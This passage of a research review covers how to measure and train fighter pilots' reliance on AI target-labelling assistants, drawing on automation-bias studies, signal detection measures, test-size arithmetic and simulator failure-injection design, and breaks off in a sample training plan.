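The cadets still made fewer errors after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. However, a score on five practice aircraft is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't remove the effect of skill completely. AI background, which covered knowledge and experience, did not predict errors after the researchers adjusted for whether a participant was a cadet. If the academy's teaching about AI protected the cadets, that measure should probably have picked up some of the benefit.

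The paper also reports that cadets and civilians were equally likely to reject correct advice from the AI, at 44.4% and 45.1%, but these figures are weak evidence of how often either group turned down good advice. They are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the AI was right in only about half of those trials. Read literally, they would mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, they include many trials in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. Reliable evidence that the two groups were equally likely to reject correct advice would be important, because it would mean that the cadets had avoided over-reliance without reducing under-reliance.

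The study tested cadets rather than fighter pilots, and classifying pictures in a 12-minute survey is much easier than doing it in a cockpit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military, but that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. That is a reasonable hope, but the study compared two groups without training either, so it did not test whether such training works.

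### Where experience would help, and where it might not

Experienced people seem to be good at tracking which sources to trust. This helps when one aircraft is faulty or one adviser is poorly tested, but not when a usually reliable source makes a mistake. The pilot then has to find the error in the evidence about a particular emitter. Knowing how radars and decoys behave should help, because the pilot can then work out which reading to open and what a real radar would look like there. The results fit this idea, since the cadets were better than the civilians at both identifying aircraft and resisting wrong advice.

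Experienced pilots have no more attention available than novices, and their experience doesn't cover errors they have never encountered. A pilot with 2,000 hours in the F-16 has seen many sensors fail but may never have seen an AI mislabel a decoy with high confidence. That pilot is as much a novice with this kind of error as the students in Berlin were.

Experienced pilots may therefore need different practice from new ones. They might gain little from exercises where one CCA is obviously faulty, because the 13 pilots in Lyons's experiment seem to have handled such faults well without special training. They would probably learn more from errors that all four aircraft share. New pilots might first need to learn to classify emitters by hand. None of these studies tested either idea or any other training on AI errors.

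The difference between the two groups may also change with time. The experienced pilots in these studies learned to fly and fight before they had AI assistants. Pilots who use AI from their first day of training could reach 2,000 flight hours without having classified many emitters by themselves. With less of this practice, they may not catch the AI's mistakes as well as today's experienced pilots do.

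## How to measure whether a pilot's reliance has improved

To find out whether pilots rely on the AI better after training with AI failures, an instructor has to record how they act when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as well as ask them how much they trust it. Asking is easiest, but their answers are a poor guide to what they will do in the cockpit.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

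In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether aviators' trust in automation predicts how they use it. Seventeen Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could switch on automation for any of the tasks whenever they liked, and the computer prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation.

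Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this automation. Those who generally trusted automation more also reported more trust after the trials. But neither score predicted how often they switched the automation on by choice, how often they accepted a prompt, or how long they left it on. The task and the workload mattered more, as aviators chose automation more often for tracking and resource management, and accepted more prompts when they felt busier.

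Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect. A simple correlation in a sample that size must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. However, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed a larger body of experiments and also found that the average correlation between people's trust in automation and their use of it was "quite low". Making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A training course might likewise change pilots' trust scores much more than their behaviour.

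*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.43, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they agreed with it. Even that accounts for only 18% of the variation in agreement. The paper also reports negative correlations within separate groups of participants, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret.

A questionnaire might predict pilots' behaviour better if it also measured their confidence in their own judgement. The dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments in which people used automation more when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in themselves.

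But even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the behaviour was sensible. The Army aviators used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough. Using them equally could have been a sound decision, since the aviators scored higher when they used automation more, or it could mean that they hadn't noticed the difference. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, appropriate reliance depends on whether a person's trust changes with evidence of how well the system performs, and whether their actions suit the risk.

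### Recording what the pilot does

How often a pilot follows the AI's wrong labels means little unless the instructor also records how often the pilot follows its right ones. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, which is even less informative by itself, because a pilot who follows 90 labels out of 100 may have rejected the ten wrong ones or ten of the right ones.

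Instructors can also record whether pilots open the readings they need to verify a label, and then ask them what the readings showed, as the Berlin experimenters did.

When the AI flies an aircraft, an instructor can measure how long the pilot takes to step in after an error. The average time can mislead if it leaves out errors the pilot missed. Suppose one pilot takes over after 3, 4 and 5 seconds and misses two other errors, while a second pilot catches all five, after 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 seconds. The first pilot's average is 4 seconds and the second's is 6, although the second did better. The instructor should report missed errors alongside the times, and also count unnecessary takeovers.

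Counting how often pilots take over from the AI, without checking whether each takeover was necessary, can hide over-reliance. In the briefing *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a US Air Force colonel proposed measuring autonomous combat aircraft by flight hours per disengagement, much as self-driving car companies count miles per disengagement. A high figure could mean that the AI flies well, or that the pilot doesn't notice its mistakes.

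Eye tracking shows where pilots look without interrupting them. It is especially useful when the AI reports nothing, because the pilot may have no label to accept or reject and no page to open. But it can't show whether the pilot understood what was on the display.

### Telling better judgement from suspicion

A pilot who follows fewer wrong labels after training may have become better at spotting them or more suspicious of every label. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for an AI's mistakes, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how people take an AI's advice.

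The theory assumes that each label seems more or less believable to the pilot. Right labels usually seem more believable than wrong ones, but not always. The pilot follows any label that seems believable enough. A more suspicious pilot sets a higher standard, and so follows fewer wrong labels and fewer right ones. A pilot with better judgement sees a bigger difference between right and wrong labels.

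Two formulas measure these qualities, where *H* is the share of right labels the pilot follows and *F* is the share of wrong ones:

discrimination: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

general suspicion: c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a pilot follows wrong labels as often as right ones, d′ is zero. The value of c is negative if the pilot tends to follow labels and positive if the pilot tends to reject them.

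Suppose two trainees start with the same habits and take different courses. The last column assumes that 90 of every 100 labels are right.

| | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trainees before training | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 88 |
| Trainee A after training | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 | 70 |
| Trainee B after training | 93% | 40% | 1.73 | −0.61 | 90 |

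Both trainees have halved their over-reliance, so an instructor who looked only at wrong labels would rate the two courses equally. But trainee A's d′ has hardly changed. This trainee has become more suspicious and now rejects 29% of right labels, up from 5%. Trainee B is now much better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

Adding over-reliance and under-reliance together would not have separated a change in suspicion from an improvement in judgement. A change in suspicion leaves the total fixed only if the pilot ignores the evidence completely. Trainee A could already spot some wrong labels at the start, so a change in suspicion alone could change the total. It fell from 85% to 69% without any real improvement in judgement.

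More suspicion sometimes does more good than harm. Per 100 labels, trainee A now follows about 4 fewer wrong ones and rejects about 22 more right ones. That is an improvement only if following a wrong label does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Trainee B follows 4 fewer wrong labels and rejects only about 2 more right ones, which is much better. An air force would have to decide how harmful each mistake is before deciding how suspicious its pilots should be.

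People are often poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including doctors diagnosing skin cancer. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. They also give a positive c, which means people tended to reject advice, even though the AI was right 77% of the time overall. Pilots who see a label before forming their own opinion may behave differently. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in how skilled and unskilled people took advice, so a pilot's skill at classifying emitters may be a poor substitute for measuring d′ directly.

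*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that participants who accepted more of the right advice also tended to reject more of the wrong advice. If participants had differed mainly in how suspicious they were, those who accepted more of the right advice would have tended to reject less of the wrong advice. Some people therefore seem to be better than others at judging advice, or at least to put more effort into it.

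The formulas fail when a trainee follows all of the right labels or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of trials. A trainee who follows none of 5 wrong labels gets a corrected rate of 8.3%, while one who follows none of 20 gets 2.4%. The second trainee's d′ is about 0.6 higher, although neither made a mistake. Instructors should therefore compare d′ only between tests with similar numbers of right and wrong labels.

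### Measuring trust in flight and in the field

The US defence research agency DARPA funds the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which develops AI that can fly a fighter in a dogfight. Javorsek describes a way to measure a pilot's trust in such an AI. The pilot commands a mission from an aircraft that largely fights by itself, while a tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the AI should spend more time on the mission and less watching the AI fly.

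*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a similar method in real aircraft. In nine short combat scenarios, nine pilots each carried out a mission task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze between the agent and their other work, and their mental workload. They concluded that all three could indicate trust in real time.

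They validated these indicators against traditional trust questionnaires and left it to later research to determine whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low. Agreement with a questionnaire suggests that the indicators measure trust faster and with less interruption, but it can't show that the trust was deserved. To show that, the researchers would need to compare how well the agent was flying at each moment with what the pilot did.

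*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which ACE partly funded, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots flew in live combat manoeuvres while experimenters simulated an AI in control of the aircraft. With the system on, the pilots performed better at their tasks, reported lower workload and trusted the AI more.

Better performance with less effort is a benefit, but more trust could be good or bad. If the pilots had been watching a reliable AI too closely, trusting it more would free attention for the mission. If they already trusted it too much, trusting it more would make them slower to notice an error. The three results don't show which was true of these pilots, or whether they would have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

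*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a briefing on a similar project, defines over-trust and under-trust in a way that could help. A pilot over-trusts the AI by thinking it is better than the pilot at a task when it is worse, and under-trusts it by making the opposite mistake. Suppose a pilot would judge 85% of emitters correctly without help and believes the AI is right 95% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the pilot over-trusts it. If it is right 90% of the time, the pilot still overestimates it, but letting it decide is the better choice, so this doesn't count as over-trust.

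Taylor points out that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the AI less. It also needs a reliable estimate of how well the AI is doing. Taylor's team found such an estimate hard to provide when they tried to show pilots the AI's chance of winning the next 30 seconds of a dogfight.

In 2023 the Pentagon established a research centre devoted to this problem, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which also studies whether military AI deserves trust. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published the centre's guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, *CaTE Guidebook for TEVV of LAWS* (Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues, 2025).

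The centre's work with soldiers shows how hard it is to write a good trust questionnaire. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop war game to live firing with drones and armed four-legged robots. They wrote their own questions because existing questionnaires did not cover the dangers of battle. Some of the new questions asked soldiers to compare the AI with a human "battle buddy".

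The soldiers' answers did not follow the pattern the researchers expected. One group of questions that expressed trust counted against trust in the statistical analysis. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked about two things at once. They plan to improve it, and were still analysing recordings of how the soldiers behaved. The project therefore doesn't yet offer air forces a proven questionnaire. Its soldiers also worked with ground robots and small drones, which they had more time to watch than a fighter pilot would.

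### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a pilot finishes a course and then follows none of the five wrong labels in a test. Someone who usually follows 45% of wrong labels would avoid all five about 5% of the time, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the pilot's true over-reliance rate is below 45%.

A pilot whose true rate is *p* avoids all of *n* errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper bound:

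highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Wrong labels in the test, none followed | Highest plausible over-reliance rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

To show that a pilot follows fewer than 5% of wrong labels, a test needs 59 wrong labels if the pilot follows none of them, or 93 if the pilot follows one. If each mission had five labels, as in Scielzo and Lin's experiment, and one label in ten were wrong, it would take 118 missions to present 59 wrong labels. Making more of the labels wrong would shorten the test, but pilots would probably notice and become more careful than they would be in service.

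A short test can't reliably separate good pilots from poor ones. Suppose pilots pass only if they follow none of five wrong labels. A pilot who follows 20% of wrong labels in the long run would pass about a third of the time, while one who follows 5% would fail nearly a quarter of the time. With 20 wrong labels, almost every pilot with the 20% rate would fail, but so would 64% of those with the 5% rate. A short test is better at finding pilots with serious problems. If a pilot follows four of five wrong labels, their long-run rate is very likely above a third.

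Evaluating a course is easier because researchers can combine the results of many pilots. Suppose untrained pilots follow 40% of wrong labels and the course is supposed to halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 82 independent decisions about wrong labels from trained pilots and 82 from a comparison group. One pilot's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than decisions from different people. If each pilot faced five wrong labels and the correlation between a pilot's decisions were 0.2, each group would need about 30 pilots, compared with 17 if the decisions were independent. Highland and colleagues had nine pilots in total, and Lyons and colleagues had 13.

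The first-failure effect makes the problem harder because each pilot can meet a first error only once, so no test can measure how often an individual pilot would miss one. Averaging a pilot's responses to five errors would hide the first response, which matters most. People may catch a second error after missing the first, as happened in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. If researchers counted only the first error after training, they would need about 82 pilots in each group to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share who miss it. They would need only about a dozen per group if training helped pilots as much as it helped the students in that experiment.

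Some pilots may still be unsafe even when the course average is good. If 30 pilots each face five wrong labels and follow 10% of them overall, 15 pilots could have made one mistake each, or three pilots could have followed every wrong label they saw. Those three would need more training, even though the course had worked for everyone else.

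## How to design AI failures for a flight simulator

An instructor who injects AI failures has to choose which errors to use, how often, how predictable to make them, what to tell trainees beforehand and when to repeat the practice. Hardly anyone has tested these choices for AI assistants. The closest evidence comes from airline pilots who practised with mechanical failures and alarms, and simple arithmetic helps in deciding how often to inject errors.

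### Which failures to inject

In the Berlin experiments, practice protected students mainly against the kind of failure they had practised, so an instructor needs a way to sort AI failures into kinds. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) opened a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about how to do this. They argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and proposed three main groups: isolated faults in one part of the automation, failures caused by the way several parts interact, and breakdowns between the automation and its user.

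Fifteen commentaries followed. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a different list of failures, based on how each one comes about. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | How it might look with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, motor, data link or power supply fails | One aircraft's receiver drifts and places a radar on the wrong hill |
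| Design-induced | The automation works as built, in a situation its designers did not foresee | Software that learned from land-based radars labels a ship's radar a decoy |
| Coordination | The person and the automation use different information, or the automation acts too fast to follow | An uncrewed aircraft turns away from a threat that the pilot's display does not show |
| Systemic | Several automated functions compete for attention or interfere with each other | One program switches off a sensor to avoid detection, and another treats its silence as proof that no radar is there |

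Critics objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the 13 specific failures on Skraaning and Jamieson's list. After any failure, a crew's first job is to regain control of the aircraft, often by switching off the automation, and they can look for the cause later. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that the evidence was missing and said they were testing how nuclear operators respond to failures caused by interactions between parts.

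The objection is strong for an autopilot, because a pilot can disconnect it without knowing what went wrong. It is weaker for an AI that labels targets, because the pilot has to decide whether to believe the next label, and that depends on what caused the failure. A shared software fault is a reason to doubt the labels from all four aircraft, while a damaged sensor is a reason to doubt only the labels from one.

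Given the Berlin results, an instructor should start with differences the pilot can see, such as a wrong label, a missing label or an aircraft flying in an odd place. The hidden cause of a failure is worth varying when the cause changes what the pilot should do next.

An AI error can also reach the pilot through another person. Cooke argued in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* for studying failures within whole systems of people and machines. In a simulated mission, a wingman could read out a wrong AI label over the radio, and the pilot might take it for the wingman's own judgement.

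Real failures also tend to come with other problems. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure of this software with an existing checklist. But in the accidents the faulty sensor also set off many alarms, so the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the nose began to drop. Similarly, an instructor who injects a wrong label into an otherwise quiet mission gives trainees an easier problem than they might face in combat, where jamming that corrupts the AI's labels would probably also disrupt the pilot's radio and radar.

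### Why AI errors are hard to imitate

A simulator can easily imitate a dead sensor, but the mistakes of software that learned from examples are harder to imitate because many of them look reasonable. For example, the AI is most likely to mistake a decoy for a radar when the decoy's signal resembles a radar's. If an instructor only changes the label on an ordinary decoy, all four sensor pages will contradict the label, and a trainee who glances at any of them will catch the error. The trainee then learns that AI errors are easy to find, which may not be true in real flights.

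A better method is to change the simulated world and let the real software make its own mistake. The instructor could add a more convincing decoy, or put a ridge between the emitter and three of the aircraft. The sensor pages would then be as ambiguous as they would be in flight.

Several aircraft can make the same mistake. Suppose each of four aircraft mislabels a certain decoy 10% of the time. All four will be wrong together once in 10,000 encounters if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the errors come entirely from software they share. Trainees who see only one aircraft fail at a time would learn to trust agreement between aircraft too much.

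An enemy will also try to cause errors. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time in testing could be wrong far more often against an enemy who has studied it, and its errors would come at moments that suit the enemy. To prepare pilots for this, an air force could ask a separate team to invent decoys and tactics that fool the AI, then build missions around the ones that work.

A software update can change which errors the AI makes, so after each update someone would have to rerun the scenarios in which the AI failed, drop the ones it now gets right, and look for new failures.

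Such a collection contains only errors that people have already found. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators are partly there to handle what designers failed to foresee, and they expect training with failures to remain necessary when automation uses AI. The simulation should therefore include some errors that nobody has yet seen the AI make, though an instructor can only guess what these might be.

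### How often the AI should fail

A good AI fails too rarely for trainees to learn from its natural errors, so an instructor has to raise the error rate. The danger is that trainees will expect the same rate in service and check too much. How much harm this does depends on when a check is worthwhile:

check when *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on the error, and *c* is what the pilot gives up by checking, mostly time and attention. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, because a check helps only if the AI is wrong and the pilot notices.

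Suppose acting on a wrong label is 200 times as bad as having to make a check, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that a label is wrong, is above 1 / (0.8 × 200), or 0.625%. A pilot should check an AI that is wrong 2% of the time but not one that is wrong 0.5% of the time. A trainee who learned from a simulator in which 20% of labels were wrong, and who still expects that rate, will check both.

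| How often the AI is wrong | Loss prevented by checking 1,000 labels | Cost of the checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |
| 2% | 3,200 | 1,000 | +2,200 |
| 20% | 32,000 | 1,000 | +31,000 |

On these figures, a pilot loses less by checking too much than by checking too little. Needlessly checking the very reliable AI loses 200 units per 1,000 labels, while failing to check the less reliable one loses 2,200.

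If the pilot is also avoiding a missile, a check might do 10 units of harm, which raises the threshold for checking to 6.25%. Checking 1,000 labels from the AI that is wrong 2% of the time would then do 10,000 units of harm to prevent 3,200. If pilots carry the habit of checking from training into combat, an exaggerated error rate in training therefore does the most harm in the most dangerous moments.

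The rule also assumes that checking never makes things worse. If checking leads a pilot to reject a correct label 1% of the time, and each such mistake loses 50 units, the threshold in quiet conditions rises from 0.625% to about 0.93%.

Pilots can do better by using separate error rates for different groups of labels than by applying one rate to all of them. Suppose, as in the earlier debriefing example, that 8 of the 20 labels that depend on one aircraft are wrong, but only 2 of the other 80 are. The average error rate is 10%, so a busy pilot who knows only the average should check all 100 labels, for a net benefit of 600 units. A pilot who checks only the 20 risky labels gains 1,080 units.

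There is good reason to tie injected errors to particular conditions. Many laboratory experiments inject failures at random, so participants can learn how often the aid fails but not when. If the simulated AI fails mostly under jamming, a trainee can learn to expect frequent errors then without distrusting the AI in other conditions.

Instructors could also reduce the distortion by telling trainees the AI's true error rate and explaining why the simulator shows more errors. This is easy to do, but people seem to learn less from descriptions than from experience, so it may not be enough.

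Mixing in sorties without errors would let trainees also experience a reliable AI and keep them from treating each sortie as a hunt for the planted mistake. The number of errors should vary too, because a trainee who knows that every sortie has exactly one can stop checking after finding it. But error-free sorties can't bring the average error rate down to a realistic level, because too many would be needed. With five emitters per sortie, a trainee who met five errors would need 50 sorties to experience a 2% error rate, and 200 to experience 0.5%. Nobody seems to have tested how well any of these remedies works.

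### Practising the check itself

A very high error rate may still be useful in short drills outside the simulated mission. Hurault and colleagues gave French aircrew a drill of this kind, in which half of the simulated AI's statements were false. In each trial, the aircrew saw a picture of a target and a reference object, along with a statement, supposedly from an uncrewed aircraft, describing where the target was relative to the object. They had to say whether the statement was correct.

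Hurault and colleagues tested 40 aircrew in a simulated low-level flight before the training and again 24 hours later. The error rate of the 18 who trained for 45 minutes fell from 48% to 25%, while that of the 22 who did not train fell from 51% to 43%. The average answer time fell from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds in the trained group and from 7.9 to 7.1 seconds in the other group.

Guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50%, so both groups initially did no better than chance. The training seems to have taught aircrew to compare a sentence with a picture. In the checking rule, this raised *q* and lowered *c*, so more of the AI's outputs became worth checking.

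The drill could not teach aircrew when to check the AI, because they had to judge every sentence and an AI that is wrong half the time gives nobody a reason to follow it. The aircrew's error rates combine false sentences they accepted with true ones they rejected, so these rates don't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance fell. Even so, an air force could use short drills like this to teach pilots to read the evidence, tell them that the AI's error rate is artificial, and keep that rate much lower in full simulated missions.

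### How predictable to make the errors

Pilots who always practise the same failure at the same moment may cope well in a similar test and badly in a real emergency. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) studied part of this problem in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, which compared how pilots recovered from expected and surprise stalls.

Dutch researchers later tested whether less predictable practice helps. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of an unfamiliar light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots repeated the same failures in blocks and knew beforehand what would fail. The other ten knew only that something would fail. The researchers mixed the types of failure for this second group and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected. After the first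 run with each failure, these pilots learned what had failed and how to respond.

All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of problems at a different airport. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

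The difference is very large for such small groups, and both groups flew for the same amount of time. During training, the pilots with varied practice often took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the methods by training performance would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Varied practice did not help in another surprise test, though, in which the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. The two groups did about equally well. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, which did not help them with a faulty display. An instructor who varies AI errors should likewise choose examples that share a principle, such as the principle that a label is weak when only one aircraft can see the emitter. The pilots also took the tests straight after practising, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

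Too much variety may also be harmful. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier experiment in which participants later performed a procedure worse if their practice had varied too little or too much. New pilots might therefore start with a few clear examples of one kind of AI error before seeing a mixture.

A wrong label also differs from an engine failure because it may not surprise the pilot. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. A wrong label on a tablet is neither loud nor sudden, and it becomes puzzling only if the pilot notices that it conflicts with something else. The pilots in the Dutch experiment could easily tell that something was wrong with their aircraft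 and had to work out what it was, whereas a pilot with an AI assistant first has to notice that there is a problem.

Warning trainees before a sortie gives away more with AI errors than with engine failures, because the hardest part of handling an AI error is noticing it. Trainees who know that the next sortie contains a wrong label will look for it. A general warning at the start of the course gives away less. Instructors could tell trainees that the AI will sometimes be wrong, that it will be wrong more often than in service, and that some sorties will have no errors. Some errors should also appear in sorties about something else, such as avoiding missiles, so that pilots don't associate them only with lessons about AI.

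### When practice teaches the wrong habit

Failure injection can become negative training if it teaches pilots to ignore something they should act on. A pilot who gets several false missile warnings in the simulator might hesitate when a real one comes.

Landman and colleagues studied a similar risk for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Instructors sometimes overrule a trainee's correct response to an alarm to save simulator time. To test whether this does harm, the researchers had 38 airline pilots practise approaches in a simulated business jet. For half of them, a terrain warning sounded during one approach to a mountain airport. The instructor told these pilots that they should normally respond to the warning, but could carry on this time to practise something else. In another approach, the same pilots lost sight of the runway, and the instructor told them to land anyway.

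In the tests that followed, every pilot in both groups correctly abandoned the landing when the runway lights disappeared. When an unexpected terrain warning sounded, 13 of the 19 overruled pilots responded, as did 12 of the 19 other pilots. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly or how well they responded either. But six of the overruled pilots said that the training had influenced their decision. Two responded late, after 6.6 and 4.7 seconds, when the group average was 2.7 seconds, and one of them wrote, "We were allowed to ignore that one. Now we were meant to respond?" The other four ignored the warning.

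The report's abstract says that 32% of the participating pilots were confused, but the six confused pilots were 32% of the 19 who had been overruled and 16% of all 38. Landman and colleagues treat the comments as a sign of negative training. They could be right, but seven pilots who had never been overruled also ignored the warning, usually because they could see the terrain and thought the alarm was faulty. Some of the four who blamed their training might therefore have ignored it anyway. However, with 19 pilots per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm.

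In an earlier report, also called *Negative transfer of training*, the same group tested a related method, in which instructors let a stall develop past the alarm so that trainees can practise recovering. The group found no evidence that this delayed pilots' responses to an unexpected stall. The two experiments suggest that brief exposure to the wrong habit does little measurable damage to experienced pilots, but they don't cover new pilots or months of repeated exposure.

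Landman and colleagues advise instructors who must overrule a trainee to explain clearly why, and to say that the trainee's decision was right. This is sensible, but the instructor in the experiment had already told pilots that they should normally respond to the warning, and six still said that being overruled had affected them. A stronger precaution is never to let trainees practise the wrong response. If a pilot rejects a wrong label and the instructor needs the attack to go ahead for some other lesson, restarting the mission is better than ordering the attack.

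The terrain warning in this experiment was also unrealistic, because it sounded at a set distance from the runway regardless of where the aircraft was relative to the mountains. The alarm confused some pilots because it contradicted what they could see, and two suspected an error in the simulator. An AI error that doesn't fit the simulated world could have the same effect, and trainees would then learn to spot the simulator's faults, which wouldn't help them in a real aircraft.

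Simulating false alarms requires even more caution when pilots must always obey the system. Pilots have no time to check Auto-GCAS, for example, so practising with its false alarms could do little except make them hesitate. An instructor who has to teach such a failure could use a classroom rather than the simulator.

### Training compared with help in flight

The AI could instead help pilots while they are deciding. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that adapts its behaviour to how much the user trusts it. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions with a simulated AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. For each decision, they answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

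Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10–23% at those moments and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Giving the same explanations every time was generally less helpful.

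These results show a closer link between trust and behaviour than the aviation studies did. This is partly because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated their correlations from averages at each trust level, which hides much of the variation between individual decisions.

A simpler measure also made people follow wrong advice less often on the science questions. When their trust was high, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. But the aircrew in Hurault and colleagues' study had at most ten seconds for a whole decision. The explanations came with a 15-second wait, which would be even less practical in combat.

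The AI also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. People in the experiment reported their trust after every decision, but pilots in combat can't. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's recent decisions and results, but not accurately enough to identify when it was very high or very low. The participants also learned the correct answer every time, while a pilot may never find out whether an emitter was a decoy.

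Help of this kind works only while it is switched on, and the experiment did not test whether people judged advice better afterwards. But pilots can still use what they learned in training when an aircraft lacks such a feature or they have no time for an explanation. An air force could combine the two by using forced pauses and counter-arguments early in simulator training, then removing them. The instructor could also ask trainees after each sortie how much they trust the AI, and inject the next error when their trust is high. Neither idea has been tested with pilots.

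### When to repeat the practice

There is little evidence about how long the benefit of failure practice lasts, because the process-control experiments tested participants at most a week after practice. Any figure for how often pilots need a refresher is therefore a guess.

Pilots will rarely see AI errors in routine flying. A pilot who sees 20 labels a month from an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time will see a wrong one about once every ten months. Adding an occasional error to ordinary simulator sessions would probably be better than running one course a year, because it would remind pilots that errors happen without making them seem common.

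Instructors can use the first injected error after a long gap in training to judge whether the gap was too long. If many pilots in a squadron miss the error after six months but few miss it after three, six months is too long. An air force should also repeat the training when a software update changes the AI's weaknesses or an enemy introduces a new decoy, even if its pilots practised recently.

### A sample block of sorties

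The following illustrative plan is for a pilot who is new to the AI assistant. Each sortie has five emitters. At the start, the instructor tells the pilot the AI's true error rate and gives the general warning described above.

| Sortie | When | What the AI gets wrong | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1 | Nothing, because the AI is off | Learn to classify emitters from the sensor readings |
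| 2 | Day 1 | Nothing | See what the AI does well |
| 3 | Day 2 | Labels a decoy as a radar when only one aircraft has a clear view | Meet a first wrong label |
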